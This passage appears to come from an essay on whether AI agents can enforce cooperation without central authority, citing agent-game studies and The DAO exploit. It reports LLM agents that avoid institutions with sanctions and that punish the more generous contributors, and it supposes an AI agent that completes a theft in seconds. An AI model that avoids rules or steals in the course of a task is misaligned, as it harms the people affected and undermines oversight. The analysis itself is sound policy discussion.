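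Human groups often cooperate without central control, as the villagers Ostrom studied did, but the evidence for AI agents is discouraging. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes simulations in which four language-model agents could each contribute tokens to a common pot. In the human experiments, letting players pay to punish one another raised final-round contributions by about 12 tokens. Among the AI agents, it lowered them by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on the size of the model. Agents that contributed more tended to attract more punishment, which weakens the incentive to contribute. Punished agents did not retaliate in the next round, so the agents seem to have punished without much regard to earlier rounds.

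Another weakness of voluntary institutions is that the agents that most need rules may not join. In the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, the most generous agents, which ran on Llama-3.3-70B, chose the group with sanctions 99.6% of the time, while the least generous, which ran on o1-mini, chose it 28% of the time. A voluntary institution can still work if its members refuse to deal with outsiders and the outsiders need something from them.

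Sutton favours agents trained by reinforcement learning, which might also behave differently from these language models. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which reinforcement-learning agents coped better with sudden losses of resources, while language-model agents coped better with hostile newcomers. If that holds more widely, Sutton's agents would be worse at dealing with hostile newcomers, a task that self-enforcement depends on.

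Enforcement by agents needs the least central authority, but somebody still has to keep reliable names and shared records. It also tends to favour the strongest agents, which can punish others with little effort and little risk of retaliation.

Blockchain users already enforce rules without a state. In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum, and diverted about $50 million. The code allowed the transfer, so the attacker had followed the rules as written. After weeks of argument, most of Ethereum's users adopted a new version of the ledger that returned the money, while a minority who objected kept the old one running. They had time to decide because the fund's code held the diverted money for 28 days, whereas an AI agent that could complete a theft in seconds would leave no time for a vote.
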